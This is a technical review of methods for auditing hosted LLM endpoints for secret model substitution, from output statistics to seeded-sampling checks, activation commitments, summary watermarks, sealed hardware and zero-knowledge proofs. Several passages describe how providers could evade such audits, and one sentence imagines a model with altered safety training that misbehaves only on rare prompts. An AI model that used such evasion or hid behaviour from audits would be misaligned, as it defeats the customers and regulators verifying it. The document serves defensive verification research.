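The differences found by output tests hardly overlap with the faults companies have disclosed. Gao and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues, and Lin and colleagues found many endpoints whose answers differed from a reference, but could only suggest causes. Anthropic and Novita gave causes and dates for faults that outsiders using output tests had not reported. Neither company described serving a cheaper model to save money.

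In one case, Chauvin and colleagues detected a model switch in Together AI's Mistral-7B endpoint from its answers alone, and an entry in the company's changelog confirmed it. Without that entry, the alarm would have been as ambiguous as the other seven in their study.

The lack of admitted downgrades is weak evidence that none have happened. A company has good reasons to explain a bug that its users have already noticed or a leak that security researchers are about to publish, but far less reason to announce that it has been selling a smaller model under a larger one's name. Some of the mismatches at resellers, such as the GPT-4o-mini endpoint that behaved like Qwen2.5-7B, are hard to explain any other way, and outsiders found them only by testing the answers.

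## Why a closely matched substitute escapes detection

Nearly every test described so far has trouble detecting the same substitutes: an 8-bit copy of a small model, the claimed model's previous release, and any model that answers only a small share of the requests. A better statistic can help, but the two output distributions and the number of answers limit the power of any test.

### The limit on power

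A test flags some possible samples and passes the rest. It flags an honest endpoint with probability α, the false-alarm rate, and a dishonest one with probability β, the power. The difference β − α can't be larger than the total variation distance between the two endpoints' samples, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of possible samples. Chauvin and colleagues use this distance to compare answer frequencies. If the claimed model says "blue" 50% of the time and the substitute 65%, the distance for one answer is 0.15. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate can therefore detect the substitute from one answer at most 20% of the time.

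The distance for n answers is hard to calculate directly. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is easier to work with:

D = Σ Q ln(Q/P)

The Kullback–Leibler divergence of the endpoint from the claimed model averages, over the endpoint's answers, the logarithm of how much likelier each answer is from the endpoint than from the claimed model. The probabilities of independent answers multiply, so their logarithms add. If one answer has a divergence of D, n independent answers have a divergence of nD.

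Reducing a sample to "flagged" or "passed" discards information, which never increases the divergence. Therefore

β ln(β/α) + (1 − β) ln((1 − β)/(1 − α)) ≤ nD

The left side is always at least 2(β − α)². Both expressions are zero when α = β. As α moves away from β, the left side changes at a rate of (α − β)/(α(1 − α)), and 2(β − α)² changes at a rate of 4(α − β). Because α(1 − α) is never more than ¼, the left side grows at least as fast. Rearranging gives the limit, a form of what statisticians call Pinsker's inequality:

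power ≤ false-alarm rate + √(nD/2)

Suppose the divergence is 0.0001 per answer, about the same as between a model that says "blue" 50% of the time and one that says it 50.7% of the time. With 200 answers, the square root in the formula is 0.10, so a test with a 5% false-alarm rate has at most 15% power. In the colour example, the best possible test would have only about 7%. By the formula, 80% power takes at least 11,250 answers, and the best possible test in the colour example would need about 31,000.

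An auditor can also gain power by raising D. Longer answers help because each extra token can add some divergence. The choice of prompts and settings can raise D far more, as when Chauvin and colleagues send tied prompts at a temperature close to 0.

A null hypothesis that covers several configurations (a composite null) lowers the limit on the test's power. The test has to keep its false-alarm rate low for every legitimate configuration, so D becomes the divergence between the endpoint and the legitimate configuration closest to it. If the auditor counts 4-bit copies as legitimate, an endpoint serving one has D = 0, and the test's power can't exceed 5% however many answers the auditor collects.

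### What partial substitution costs

If the substitute, with output distribution R, answers a share ρ of the requests, then Q − P = ρ(R − P). The chi-squared divergence shows what this does to the limit:

χ²(R, P) = Σ (R − P)²/P

Putting Q in place of R multiplies every squared difference by ρ², so the divergence between the endpoint and the claimed model is ρ²χ². The KL divergence is never larger than the chi-squared divergence. (The average of ln(Q/P) is at most the logarithm of the average of Q/P, which is ln(1 + χ²), and that is at most χ².) The limit becomes

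power ≤ false-alarm rate + ρ√(nχ²/2)

At a 5% false-alarm rate, a test therefore needs at least 1.125/(ρ²χ²) answers to reach 80% power. A chi-squared divergence of 0.5 corresponds to two quite different models, such as one that answers "blue" 50% of the time and one that does so 85% of the time. The table gives this minimum and an estimate of how many answers a good test would actually need. The estimate uses a formula from *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* that assumes no single answer reveals the substitute.

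| Share answered by the substitute (ρ) | Minimum for any test | Estimate for a good test |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9 | about 50 |
| 10% | 225 | about 1,240 |
| 5% | 900 | about 4,950 |
| 1% | 22,500 | about 124,000 |

A provider that substitutes another model a tenth as often saves a tenth as much money, but an auditor then needs a hundred times as many answers to detect the substitution.

### When single answers give the substitute away

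The chi-squared divergence can also be very large. If one in five of the substitute's answers is of a kind that the claimed model writes only once in 100,000 times, those answers alone contribute about 0.2²/0.00001, or 4,000, to χ². The limit above then hardly restricts the auditor.

The auditor can then flag the endpoint as soon as one such answer appears. If the substitute answers a share ρ = 10% of the requests, 2% of all answers are of this kind, and the auditor needs about 80 answers for an 80% chance of seeing at least one. At ρ = 1%, the auditor needs about 800. The number of answers needed grows in proportion to 1/ρ instead of 1/ρ².

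Even a perfect detector needs at least on the order of 1/ρ requests, where ρ is the fraction routed to the substitute. If none of the auditor's requests reaches the substitute, every answer comes from the advertised model, and a test with a 5% false-alarm rate will flag the sample at most 5% of the time. For 80% power, the auditor needs at least 15 requests at ρ = 10% and 156 at ρ = 1%.

Real audits often fall between the two rules. *API-TAIL* counts unusual answers, and its results with short answers can be compared at two values of ρ. In both columns the substitute wrote 20 answers on average:

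| Claimed model | Substitute | Power, 10% of 200 requests | Power, 5% of 400 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from another provider | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash | 0.83 | 0.57 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 0.89 | 0.51 |

Under the 1/ρ rule, the two columns would be the same. They nearly match for DeepSeek, probably because many of its answers are very unlikely under Qwen. For the closer relatives, power drops substantially. Some honest answers also count as unusual, and doubling the number of honest answers produces more of these, so the threshold has to rise. The extreme case is the method's near-total failure on long answers from the developer's own Qwen3.6-27B, which writes almost nothing that the claimed model wouldn't.

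### Setting the number of requests in advance

Zhang, Zhang and Qin built an audit around this distinction. Their method, IRIS, prompts the endpoint for short random strings, such as eight random digits, and needs only the returned text. Before querying the suspect endpoint, it estimates how many requests the audit will take, so an auditor can tell whether a given level of substitution is detectable at a reasonable cost.

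The auditor collects strings from a trusted reference and from a list of possible substitutes. A classifier uses 179 statistics of each string, such as how often each symbol occurs and how long the runs are, to estimate the probability that the reference produced it. The auditor then picks a cutoff and calls any string with a lower probability a tell. The test depends on how often the reference produces a tell (a) and how often the substitute does (q).

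Suppose a = 2% and q = 62%. If the substitute answers 20% of requests (ρ = 20%), 14% of the endpoint's strings will be tells. In 30 requests, an honest endpoint produces three or more tells about 2% of the time and the dishonest one 81% of the time, so 30 requests are enough for 80% power. If the substitute answers only 10% of requests, the auditor needs 83. Halving ρ multiplies the number of requests needed by 2.8, again between the factor of two under the 1/ρ rule and the factor of four under the 1/ρ² rule.

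The same count gives an estimate of ρ. If a share f of the endpoint's strings are tells, then

estimated ρ = (f − a)/(q − a)

With f = 14%, this gives 0.12/0.60, or 20%. If the substitute isn't on the auditor's list, q is unknown. But q can't exceed 100%, so the auditor can still conclude that the substitute answers at least about 12% of requests.

Zhang, Zhang and Qin tested IRIS on 17 models through OpenRouter, simulating dishonest endpoints by mixing real answers from two models. In one comparison, distinguishing the median pair from an honest endpoint took roughly 64 requests at ρ = 5%, 32 at 10%, 16 at 20% and 8 at 40%, in line with the 1/ρ rule. This comparison measured how well IRIS ranks dishonest endpoints above honest ones, without fixing a false-alarm rate. The version they recommend for real audits fixes the honest rate of tells in advance, and the number of requests it needs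 grows with 1/ρ².

The cheaper rule, which flags the endpoint after a single tell, is hard to use because the auditor has to know that the reference model almost never produces tells. With 800 requests, the reference model's rate must be about 1 in 16,000 or less to keep the chance of a false alarm below 5%. Confirming a rate that low takes about 48,000 answers from the reference model without a tell, which is manageable with a local copy of the weights but expensive with a paid API.

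With 80 requests and ρ = 30%, the recommended version had an average power of 0.85 and a false-alarm rate of 1.7%. It also identified the substitute, and its estimates of ρ were off by about 0.04 on average. When the researchers removed the true substitute from the list, power fell only to 0.78. But the 0.85 average covers only 218 of the 272 possible pairs, because the researchers excluded 54 whose tell rates were too similar. Many of the excluded pairs were closely related models, such as two from the Qwen3 family or two from the GPT-4 family. If the test flagged those pairs no more often than honest endpoints, average power over all 272 would be about 0.68.

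The false-alarm rate of 1.7% comes from comparing an endpoint's answers with its own earlier ones. When the researchers compared different providers of one open-weight model, IRIS flagged 14 of 15 pairs, which they attribute to real differences in quantization and software. An auditor who only wants to know whether an endpoint serves the advertised model might count most of these flags as false alarms.

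### What a passing verdict covers

An audit compares P and Q only on the prompts it sends. If a provider handles very long inputs on separate servers that still run an older version of the model, an audit with 200 short prompts never reaches those servers. D = 0 for every answer it collects, and sending more short prompts won't reveal the older version.

Drawing the prompts at random from ordinary traffic solves part of this problem. If 2% of real requests have long inputs, a sample of 200 will include about four. If an auditor can recognise every substituted answer and finds none in 200, they can be 95% confident that substitution affected less than about 1.5% of that traffic. If the test detects only 40% of substituted answers, that limit rises to about 3.7%. Both limits apply only to the mix of prompts, the account and the period that the auditor sampled.

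It also applies only if the provider treats the audit like any other traffic. Zhu and colleagues argue that a provider could recognise tests that send the same prompt many times or use specially written questions, so they take their prompts from real conversations. If nothing in a prompt marks it as part of an audit, the provider can't use its wording to decide how to answer, and the audit measures something customers experience.

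Natural prompts may look nothing like the ones a particular customer sends. A law firm that sends contracts, for example, would learn more from auditing with contracts than with ChatGPT conversations. Natural prompts also don't magnify small differences between models, as random strings, tied prompts and obscure facts do, so an auditor has to choose between a larger D and a less conspicuous test. The provider also sees more than the wording of a request, including which account sent it. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested their method against a provider who knows exactly how the audit works.

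A customer of an open-weight model could avoid some of these problems by auditing answers it has already received. *API-TAIL* needs only one answer per prompt and no reference answers to the same prompts, so it could in principle score the answers to a sample of last month's ordinary requests. The customer would still need enough requests and a model to run locally.

### Closed models have no independent reference

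Every formula above contains P, the output distribution of the claimed model. An auditor can compute P from the published weights of an open-weight model, but for a closed model, P is whatever the developer's own endpoint returns.

When a reseller's outputs differ from the developer's, an auditor can't tell from that difference alone which of them changed. If the developer is gradually moving customers to a new version, an honest reseller might fail the audit because its account and the auditor's are on different versions. Testing a third source, such as a cloud partner that also sells the model, would help. If the partner's outputs match the developer's and the reseller's don't, the reseller is more likely to be the cause.

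An outsider auditing the developer has no P, and neither benchmark scores nor a record of the endpoint's earlier answers can replace it. The developer would have to publish something more specific than a model name, such as a commitment to a fixed set of weights, before anyone could check whether it was serving the right ones.

### Equal answers don't prove equal weights

Even with a perfect reference and unlimited requests, an output test can show only that two models behave alike, because different weights can produce exactly the same outputs. For example, a network that multiplies its input by 2 and then by 3 gives the same result as one that multiplies by 3 and then by 2. Large networks have many equivalent versions, because reordering the units inside a layer, together with their connections, changes the stored weights without changing the outputs, apart from rounding.

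For many customers this doesn't matter, because they are buying summaries or code, and answers with the same distribution are equally useful whichever weights produced them. The inequality that makes a close substitute hard to detect also limits how much worse its answers can be. With D = 0.0001 per answer, the probability that an answer has any given property, such as being correct or refusing a request, can differ between the two models by at most 0.7 percentage points over the prompts in question.

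But even a small difference can matter at scale, since 0.7 percentage points amounts to 7,000 answers in a million. The guarantee also covers only average behavior. A model with altered safety training might behave normally on nearly every prompt and badly on a rare kind of request, and an audit of typical traffic would probably miss it. A regulator that has certified a particular set of weights needs to know that those weights are running, because its evidence may include tests that no customer will repeat. Researchers who study a model's internal workings need the same assurance, as does a customer who paid extra for full precision, even if the cheaper copy's answers are just as good.

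A pass also doesn't establish that D is small, because the audit may have had too few answers to detect a large difference. The reassurance above applies only if the auditor has estimated how large a difference the test would have caught.

### What theory proves about providers that adapt

Researchers have studied audits of adaptive providers more formally in fairness testing. The model there makes yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan, and the auditor tries to measure the demographic parity gap, which is the difference between two groups' approval rates.

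Yan and Zhang (2022) introduced a requirement called manipulation-proofness in *Active Fairness Auditing*. They assume that a provider can replace its model after the audit, as long as the new model gives the same answers to the auditor's questions. The audit is manipulation-proof if every model that could still be running has nearly the same parity gap as the audited one. The auditor knows what type of model the provider uses, such as a linear formula, and can use this to rule out some replacements. Yan and Zhang give an optimal way to choose the questions, and upper and lower bounds on how many any auditor needs. Choosing questions carefully can in principle take fewer queries than choosing them at random, but computing the best choice is intractable in general.

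That advantage disappears for very flexible models. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, proved that if the provider's model could follow any pattern of answers at all, no way of choosing questions beats random sampling. The range of parity gaps that remain possible after the audit is exactly

2 − (share of group 1 audited + share of group 2 audited)

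whichever people the auditor asks about and whatever the answers are. If each group has 1,000 people and the auditor asks about 100 of each, the range is 1.8 out of a maximum of 2. The provider can give any decision to the other 900 people in each group, so each group's approval rate can still vary by 0.9.

Real models can't fit every possible pattern, so the researchers extended the result to models that can fit any answers on a limited number of questions and still be accurate elsewhere. Large models often have this property. The researchers ran experiments on three sets of personal records, auditing 10% of each. The remaining range was wider for more flexible models. For the most flexible ones, it came close to the maximum of 2 on two of the sets, but the effect was much weaker on the third, which contained criminal records.

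These proofs don't apply directly to language-model endpoints, which give random answers to an unlimited variety of prompts. They also concern what a provider might do after the audit, not whether random sampling can measure an endpoint's behaviour during it. But the underlying problem carries over. An auditor can infer little about other prompts from answers to the audited ones without assuming something about the provider, and knowing that it runs some large language model rules out very little. An auditor who can't assume good faith has to keep sampling at unpredictable times.

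A provider that can recognise audit questions can falsify a few answers instead of replacing its model. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* that, with 400 questions split evenly between two groups, changing two answers is enough to hide a parity gap that exceeds the legal limit by one percentage point. If the auditor already knows the true answers to 20 of the 400 questions, the chance that at least one of the two false answers is among them is about 10%.

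Providers have had the chance to react to audits in this way. The researchers cite a 2025 Reuters report that Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names Japanese regulators used to look for scam adverts in its public ad library. Meta then reportedly ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the adverts that came up, instead of screening adverts more thoroughly.

The researchers propose making the provider answer many more questions than the auditor retrieves. A cryptographic technique, private information retrieval, lets the auditor fetch answers without revealing which ones. The researchers prove that a provider would then have to falsify substantially more answers to hide the same gap, making it more likely to be caught. If it had to falsify 5% of the answers, 20 questions with known answers would expose it about 64% of the time. But ordinary customers can't use this procedure, because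 a regulator would have to impose it.

Fingerprint tests have a similar weakness. Zhang, Li and Wang (2026) report in *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"* that a cheaper model can be adapted to pass published fingerprint tests.

### Are software-only checks unreliable?

Cai and colleagues conclude that "software-only methods are fundamentally unreliable" and recommend trusted hardware instead. Their reasons are that text-based tests need too many queries and miss subtle substitutions, and that random variation in serving defeats tests that use logprobs.

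Later work has weakened the claim about cost. *API-TAIL* cheaply detected most substitutes at ρ = 10%. Fang and colleagues report detecting substitution when it affects 5% to 10% of traffic, if the models' knowledge differs enough. In their audit of six reselling platforms, 7 of 27 platform-model combinations were inconsistent with the reference. The claim about logprobs also looks too strong, at least for monitoring changes, because Chauvin and colleagues detected very small changes by averaging over repeated requests.

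The claim about subtle substitutions has held up better. The newer text-based tests are good at detecting a model from another developer or a noticeably different model from the same family. They still mostly miss lightly quantized copies and sometimes miss the previous release, and the limit on statistical power suggests that better statistics alone won't fix this. "Fundamentally unreliable" therefore fairly describes software checks for a nearly identical substitute, but not checks for a swap between unrelated models.

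Cai and colleagues also considered dishonest providers that change their behaviour when tested, and the newer results are less informative about those. Mei and colleagues simulate a provider that substitutes at random, with the same probability for every request. Their detection rates hold for such a provider but would overstate the chance of catching one that could recognise the audit.

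## Audits that need the provider's cooperation

An outsider who sees only answers has little chance of detecting a substitute whose output distribution nearly matches the claimed model's. A cooperative provider can give auditors more evidence, such as the random numbers used to sample an answer, a record of the model's internal state or a signed report from the hardware.

### Sharing the random numbers

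Serving software chooses tokens with pseudorandom numbers, which it computes from a starting value called a seed. Anyone who knows the seed and the software's method can reproduce these numbers. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) uses the reproduced numbers to check an answer token by token against a trusted copy of the model.

Many serving programs, including vLLM, draw one random number for every token in the vocabulary, multiply it by the temperature and add it to the token's logit. The token with the highest total wins. If the random numbers follow a particular bell-like curve, the Gumbel distribution, each token's chance of winning equals its softmax probability. Suppose that three candidates have probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 at T = 1:

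| Token | Logit | Random number | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | −0.51 | 0.20 | −0.31 |
| Second | −1.20 | 1.10 | −0.10 |
| Third | −2.30 | 0.30 | −2.00 |

With this seed, an honest provider has to return the second token, even though the first is twice as likely in general. Rounding might move the totals by a hundredth or so, which isn't enough to change the winner. If the provider returns the first token instead, the verifier records a margin of 0.21:

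margin = highest total − total of the token that the provider returned

The margin is zero whenever the two sides agree. Karvonen and colleagues cap very large margins, average the margins over a batch of tokens, and flag the provider if the average is higher than honest machines produce.

A known seed makes each token much stronger evidence. Without the seed, any token the claimed model could plausibly produce is acceptable, so an auditor can detect a substitute only from how often each token appears over many requests. Suppose the claimed model answers "blue" 50% of the time and "red" otherwise, while a substitute answers "blue" 52% of the time. An auditor who counts blues needs about 4,900 answers for 80% power. With the seed, the auditor can run the claimed model on the same random numbers, and the substitute's answer will differ on 2% of requests. Suppose rounding also makes an honest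 endpoint disagree with the auditor's copy once in 1,000 requests. If the auditor flags the endpoint after two or more mismatches, about 150 answers are enough for the same power, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

Karvonen and colleagues tested three open-weight models, generating up to 512 tokens for each of 2,000 prompts. More than 98% of the tokens from honest setups matched the verifier's exactly. The table shows the AUC for the hardest of the three models, Qwen3-30B-A3B, against honest runs on two types of GPU. The middle column refers to the model's cache, which stores earlier computation while the model generates an answer.

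| Tokens checked | 4-bit weights | 8-bit cache | Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.978 | 0.832 | 0.528 |
| 300 | 0.999 | 0.922 | 0.556 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 0.979 | 0.624 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.769 |

The researchers' main result is an AUC above 0.999 for 4-bit weights within 300 tokens. But at false-alarm rates below 1%, the AUC at 300 tokens was 0.977, so 1,000 tokens (about 750 words) is a safer figure. By comparison, Gao and colleagues' simulated audits used up to 12,500 tokens each and still usually missed a 4-bit copy of Gemma-2-9B. If one long answer is enough to recognise a 4-bit copy, an auditor can judge each answer separately, which makes partial substitution much easier to find.

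The results depend on how well the verifier's setup matches the provider's. When Karvonen and colleagues ran the same Qwen weights in Hugging Face's software instead of vLLM, the average margin was 0.06, higher than the 0.05 for the 4-bit copy. An auditor who didn't know which software a provider used could mistake an honest provider for one that had quantized the model. Karvonen and colleagues left the Hugging Face runs out of the honest group in their main analysis.

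The provider does no extra computing, but it must let customers set the seed and must disclose how its software turns the seed into random numbers. The verifier runs the finished answer through the model once, which is typically three to five times faster than generating it. This requires the model's weights, so customers can't use the method on a closed model. Karvonen and colleagues have not tested it with speculative decoding, a common way to speed up serving in which a small model drafts tokens for the large one to accept or reject.

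At temperature 0 the random numbers don't affect the output, so an auditor can run the check without the provider's help. In November 2025 the researchers did this on five public endpoints for Llama-3.1-8B, scoring about 500,000 tokens from each. Groq's answers were close to the full-precision reference, and Silicon Flow's were close to an 8-bit copy, which is what it advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more, though Cerebras and DeepInfra used an older chat template that probably explains much of the gap. A check at temperature 0 can't show what the provider serves at other temperatures.

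### Returning traces of the model's internals

A misconfigured model often picks the same token as the correct one more than 95% of the time, and those matching tokens give no direct evidence of a difference. The model's internal activations differ even when the tokens match, and a second method, Activation-DiFR, compares them. The provider multiplies the several thousand activations at a token by a random matrix to get a much shorter list, for example of eight numbers. The verifier does the same with its own copy of the model and measures the distance between the two lists. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, two tokens were enough to detect 4-bit weights with an AUC of 0.9997, and 16 were enough for the 8-bit cache.

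*TOPLOC* (2025) describes an earlier scheme of this kind, in which the provider sends 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, encoding the largest values in the model's last internal layer. It reports detecting changes of model, prompt and precision with 100% accuracy and no false positives, but Karvonen and colleagues write that its single threshold for all models fails to detect small changes such as quantization. A separate detector they trained on TOPLOC's data worked, but it needed more data per token than their own method, Activation-DiFR. For the 8-bit cache, with the provider and verifier on different GPUs, TOPLOC needed 32 bytes per token to reach an AUC of 0.999, while Activation-DiFR needed 7.25.

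Both schemes establish that the claimed model could have processed the text, but not that it generated the text. Any text gives matching traces if someone runs it through the claimed model. Karvonen and colleagues argue that a provider would gain nothing by doing this, because it would have to run the claimed model anyway. But they also say that processing a finished text is several times faster than generating one, so a provider that generated the text with a cheaper model would still keep part of the saving.

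*SVIP* (2024) describes a test that doesn't require the verifier to run the whole model. Someone first trains a small network on a made-up task that it can do well only with the claimed model's internal states. The provider returns those states with each answer, and the customer checks how well the small network performs on them. This adds almost no computation for the provider, but it doesn't show that the states came from the run that produced the answer. The provider could answer with a different model and compute the states separately with the claimed one.

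### Committing before the check

A provider can't tailor its evidence to a check if it must commit to the evidence beforehand. *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (Liu, 2026) builds a protocol on this idea. The protocol uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents a model's internal state as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. For each token in an answer, the provider records the 32 strongest features and their values.

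The provider hashes each record, then hashes the results together in pairs until one 32-byte code remains, and sends this code with the answer. Changing any record would change the code. The verifier then picks a few records at random and asks the provider to reveal them, along with the neighbouring hashes needed to recompute the code.

To judge an opened record, the verifier compares it with a public library of 96 test prompts, for which Liu measured the claimed model's usual feature values:

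z = (1/32) Σⱼ |fⱼ − μⱼ| / σⱼ

Here fⱼ is the value the provider reported for feature j (or 0 if the feature isn't in the record), μⱼ is the claimed model's average value on the test prompt, and σⱼ is the normal variation between machines. The verifier averages z over the prompts and rejects the session if the average exceeds a threshold. For Qwen3-1.7B the threshold was 1.509, the highest score in 112 honest runs.

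Liu assumes a provider that knows the library, the threshold and the scoring rule, and may fine-tune the substitute to imitate the claimed model's features, but doesn't fully retrain it. He tested the protocol under this assumption with claimed models of 1.7, 2 and 9 billion parameters, and it rejected every substitute. The closest attempt, a fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B posing as Qwen3-1.7B, scored 4.19. All 11 substitutes passed an SVIP-style check and failed Liu's, but they were bound to pass the SVIP-style check because the simulated provider answered it with the genuine model. Liu's protocol added 18.5% to computing time for single requests and at most 2.1% when the server handled 32 together.

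The commitment proves that the provider chose its records before the check, but not that they came from the run that wrote the answer. Liu relies on the computing time a provider would need to produce the records separately. On his machine, running the claimed model just to produce them took 97% as long as honest service, but he doesn't claim that this would hold elsewhere. He hasn't tested models with 70 billion parameters, the size he uses to motivate the work.

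The scoring rule raises another doubt. Liu can prove that an invented record would score at least 37 because the library covers 1,472 features and a record lists only 32. But an honest record also lists only 32, and the honest runs scored much lower presumably because he compared each with a matching prompt. If so, his false-alarm figures may not hold for ordinary customers' text.

Other schemes combine commitments with occasional proofs. In *IMMACULATE* (2026), the provider publishes a hash of its full-precision model and returns a commitment to the logits with every answer. The auditor sends requests as an ordinary customer. Once they have an answer, they reveal who they are and demand a proof, so the provider has to treat every request as a possible audit. The weights stay secret, so this could work for closed models. *TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) describes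 a scheme in which the verifier doesn't have to rerun the model. It reports overheads on LLaMA2 of 0.97% of the model's running time for the provider and 0.12% for the verifier.

Commitments can also help with billing, because customers otherwise have to trust the provider's token count. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of security for hosted models, describes CoIn, a scheme for checking the hidden reasoning tokens that customers pay for but never see. The provider builds a tree of hashes over those tokens so an auditor can check the count, and a separate test looks for made-up reasoning that has little to do with the answer. CoIn's reported detection rate is up to 94.7%.

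### A secret mark in the reasoning summary

Some services hide a model's full reasoning and show the customer a short summary of it. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes SUMMARK, a method that puts a statistical mark in that summary. It needs a trusted auditor who has access to each model before the model goes into service. The auditor uses a secret key to choose about 30% of the vocabulary as that model's marked words, then trains a small add-on that makes the model use those words more often in summaries. The provider uses the add-on only while the model writes the summary, so the answer carries no mark.

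To check a summary of T tokens, the auditor counts the marked words, C, and computes

Z = (C − μ(T)) / σ(T)

where μ(T) and σ(T) are the mean and standard deviation of the count, which the auditor has estimated from other summaries by the claimed model. Suppose its 100-token summaries contain 55 marked words on average, with a standard deviation of 5. A summary with 52 scores −0.6, which is unremarkable. One with 32, about what unmarked text would contain, scores −4.6, and the auditor flags it.

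The researchers tested four models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, SUMMARK detected an average of 99.9% of substitutions on mathematics, 97.5% on general questions and 100% on programming. The lowest detection rate for any pair of models was 87.4%. Answer quality barely changed. SUMMARK also flagged 8-bit copies of three of the models at least 91% of the time, but for Qwen2.5-1.5B the rate was between 4% and 45%, depending on the subject. Translating the summaries into another language and back cut average detection on mathematics from 99.9% to 79%. When the researchers trained substitutes to imitate marked summaries, up to 63% of the imitations passed.

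Even a perfect result would cover only the summary. The researchers write that the check "does not, by itself, certify the provenance of the task-facing answer" if separate systems produce the two texts. A provider could use the claimed model for the short summary and a cheaper one for the customer's answer.

### Sealed hardware

A trusted execution environment more directly addresses the question of which weights are running. Cai and colleagues describe how to build an endpoint inside one. The processor starts a virtual machine whose memory the provider's staff can't read or alter. During startup, the processor hashes the operating system's core and startup files, one of which checks everything on the disk. The virtual machine then opens an encrypted channel to a GPU with similar protection, such as an Nvidia Hopper or Blackwell chip.

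The program that runs the model hashes the weights and confirms that each model name always goes with the same hash. It also creates an encryption key inside the sealed machine. The processor signs a report of its measurements, called an attestation. The customer checks the signature, compares the measurements with the published ones and encrypts prompts so that only this machine can read them. The key matters because an attestation alone doesn't show that a particular answer came from the machine. *AEX* (2026), a proposal for signing API responses as they pass between companies, makes a similar point.

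Attestation can reveal that a provider is serving the previous release or an 8-bit copy, because either would have a different hash. Output tests often miss these substitutions. For an open-weight model, anyone can compute the correct hash. For a closed model, the provider can keep the weights secret, and customers can still use the hash to check whether the model name refers to the same weights as last month. But the attested program has to be open source, because its hash is of little use to customers who can't find out what the program does.

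Cai and colleagues measured the cost with Llama-3-8B on one Nvidia H100:

| Measure | Requests at once | Ordinary server | Sealed server | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1 | 117 | 99 | 15.38% |
| Tokens per second | 64 | 971 | 943 | 2.88% |
| Wait for the first token | 1 | 65 ms | 71 ms | 9.23% |
| Wait for the first token | 64 | 68 ms | 79 ms | 16.18% |

Providers handle many requests at once and charge by the token, so the researchers consider 2.88% the most relevant figure. Large models run on many GPUs that constantly exchange data, so a test on one GPU doesn't measure the overhead of protecting that traffic.

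Phala, a confidential-computing provider that appears in the OpenRouter case, said in 2026 that an attacker had broken into one of its servers. Whether this undermines attestation depends on which server it was. If it was an ordinary machine that handled prompts before they reached the sealed one, the hardware guarantee didn't fail, because it never covered that machine. If the attacker got inside a sealed machine, the most likely explanation would be a flaw in its software, which attestation doesn't rule out because it identifies a program without checking it for security holes. Phala's statement fits either explanation, and in both cases the damage is to prompt privacy.

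### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust the chip maker. The provider publishes a commitment to its weights, then turns the model's calculation into a large system of equations. For each answer, it produces a proof that the committed weights satisfy those equations. The verifier can check the proof without seeing the weights or running the model.

These proofs are far too slow for everyday use. *From Models to Services* reports that a system called zkLLM takes up to 15 minutes per proof for models with up to 13 billion parameters. Karvonen and colleagues give 803 seconds for one pass through LLaMA-2-13B, and 2,646 seconds per token for another system on LLaMA-2-7B. If every token needed its own 803-second proof, a 2,000-token answer would take more than 18 days to prove. One pass over a finished answer gives the probabilities at every position, so a single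 larger proof might be enough, but it would probably still take far longer than generating the answer.

*FlashProve-Next* (2026) sets a more practical goal for closed models running in their normal production setup: a proof that anyone could check on an ordinary computer. The published commitment would cover the weights, number formats, hidden prompts and sampling rule. The proof would show that the share of the computation outside rounding tolerance and the share of tokens that break the sampling rule are both below public limits, so it would limit cheating but not rule it out.

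Such a proof shows only that the provider ran the model it committed to. If a developer commits to a smaller model from the start and sells it under the larger one's name, every proof will still be valid. Customers can compare the commitment with the published file if the weights are open, but if they are closed, customers have to trust the developer that the committed model is the one it advertised.

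### Trust, cost and commercial use

| Scheme | What the customer relies on | Cost | What stays unproved |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiFR with a shared seed | A trusted copy of the weights | One pass over each answer checked | Anything about closed models |
| Activation-DiFR, TOPLOC | A trusted copy of the weights | The same pass, plus up to about 30 bytes per token | That the model wrote the text |
| SVIP | The small network trained for the claimed model | Almost nothing for the provider | That the returned states belong to the customer's answer |
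| Committed feature traces | The public feature library and its threshold | 2.1% to 18.5% more computing time | That the records come from the run that wrote the answer |
| SUMMARK | The auditor who holds the key | One trained add-on per model | Which model wrote the answer |
| Sealed hardware | The chip maker and the published software | 2.88% to 15.38% of throughput for an 8B model | That the software is secure, and anything outside the sealed machine |
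| Zero-knowledge proofs | The proof system and the published commitment | About 13 minutes per pass for a 13B model | That the committed model is the advertised one |

Sealed hardware is the closest to commercial use. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI models in use, found that Google and Amazon both sell it as a general cloud service, but neither Vertex AI nor Bedrock lets customers use it to verify model answers through the API. Anthropic and OpenAI don't document any such feature. The survey estimates that providers could adapt the existing technology within two to three years if a regulator required it.

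Karvonen and colleagues have released their code for vLLM, and customers of open-weight models can already use it at temperature 0. At other temperatures, customers need a provider that lets them set the seed and uses a published sampling method.
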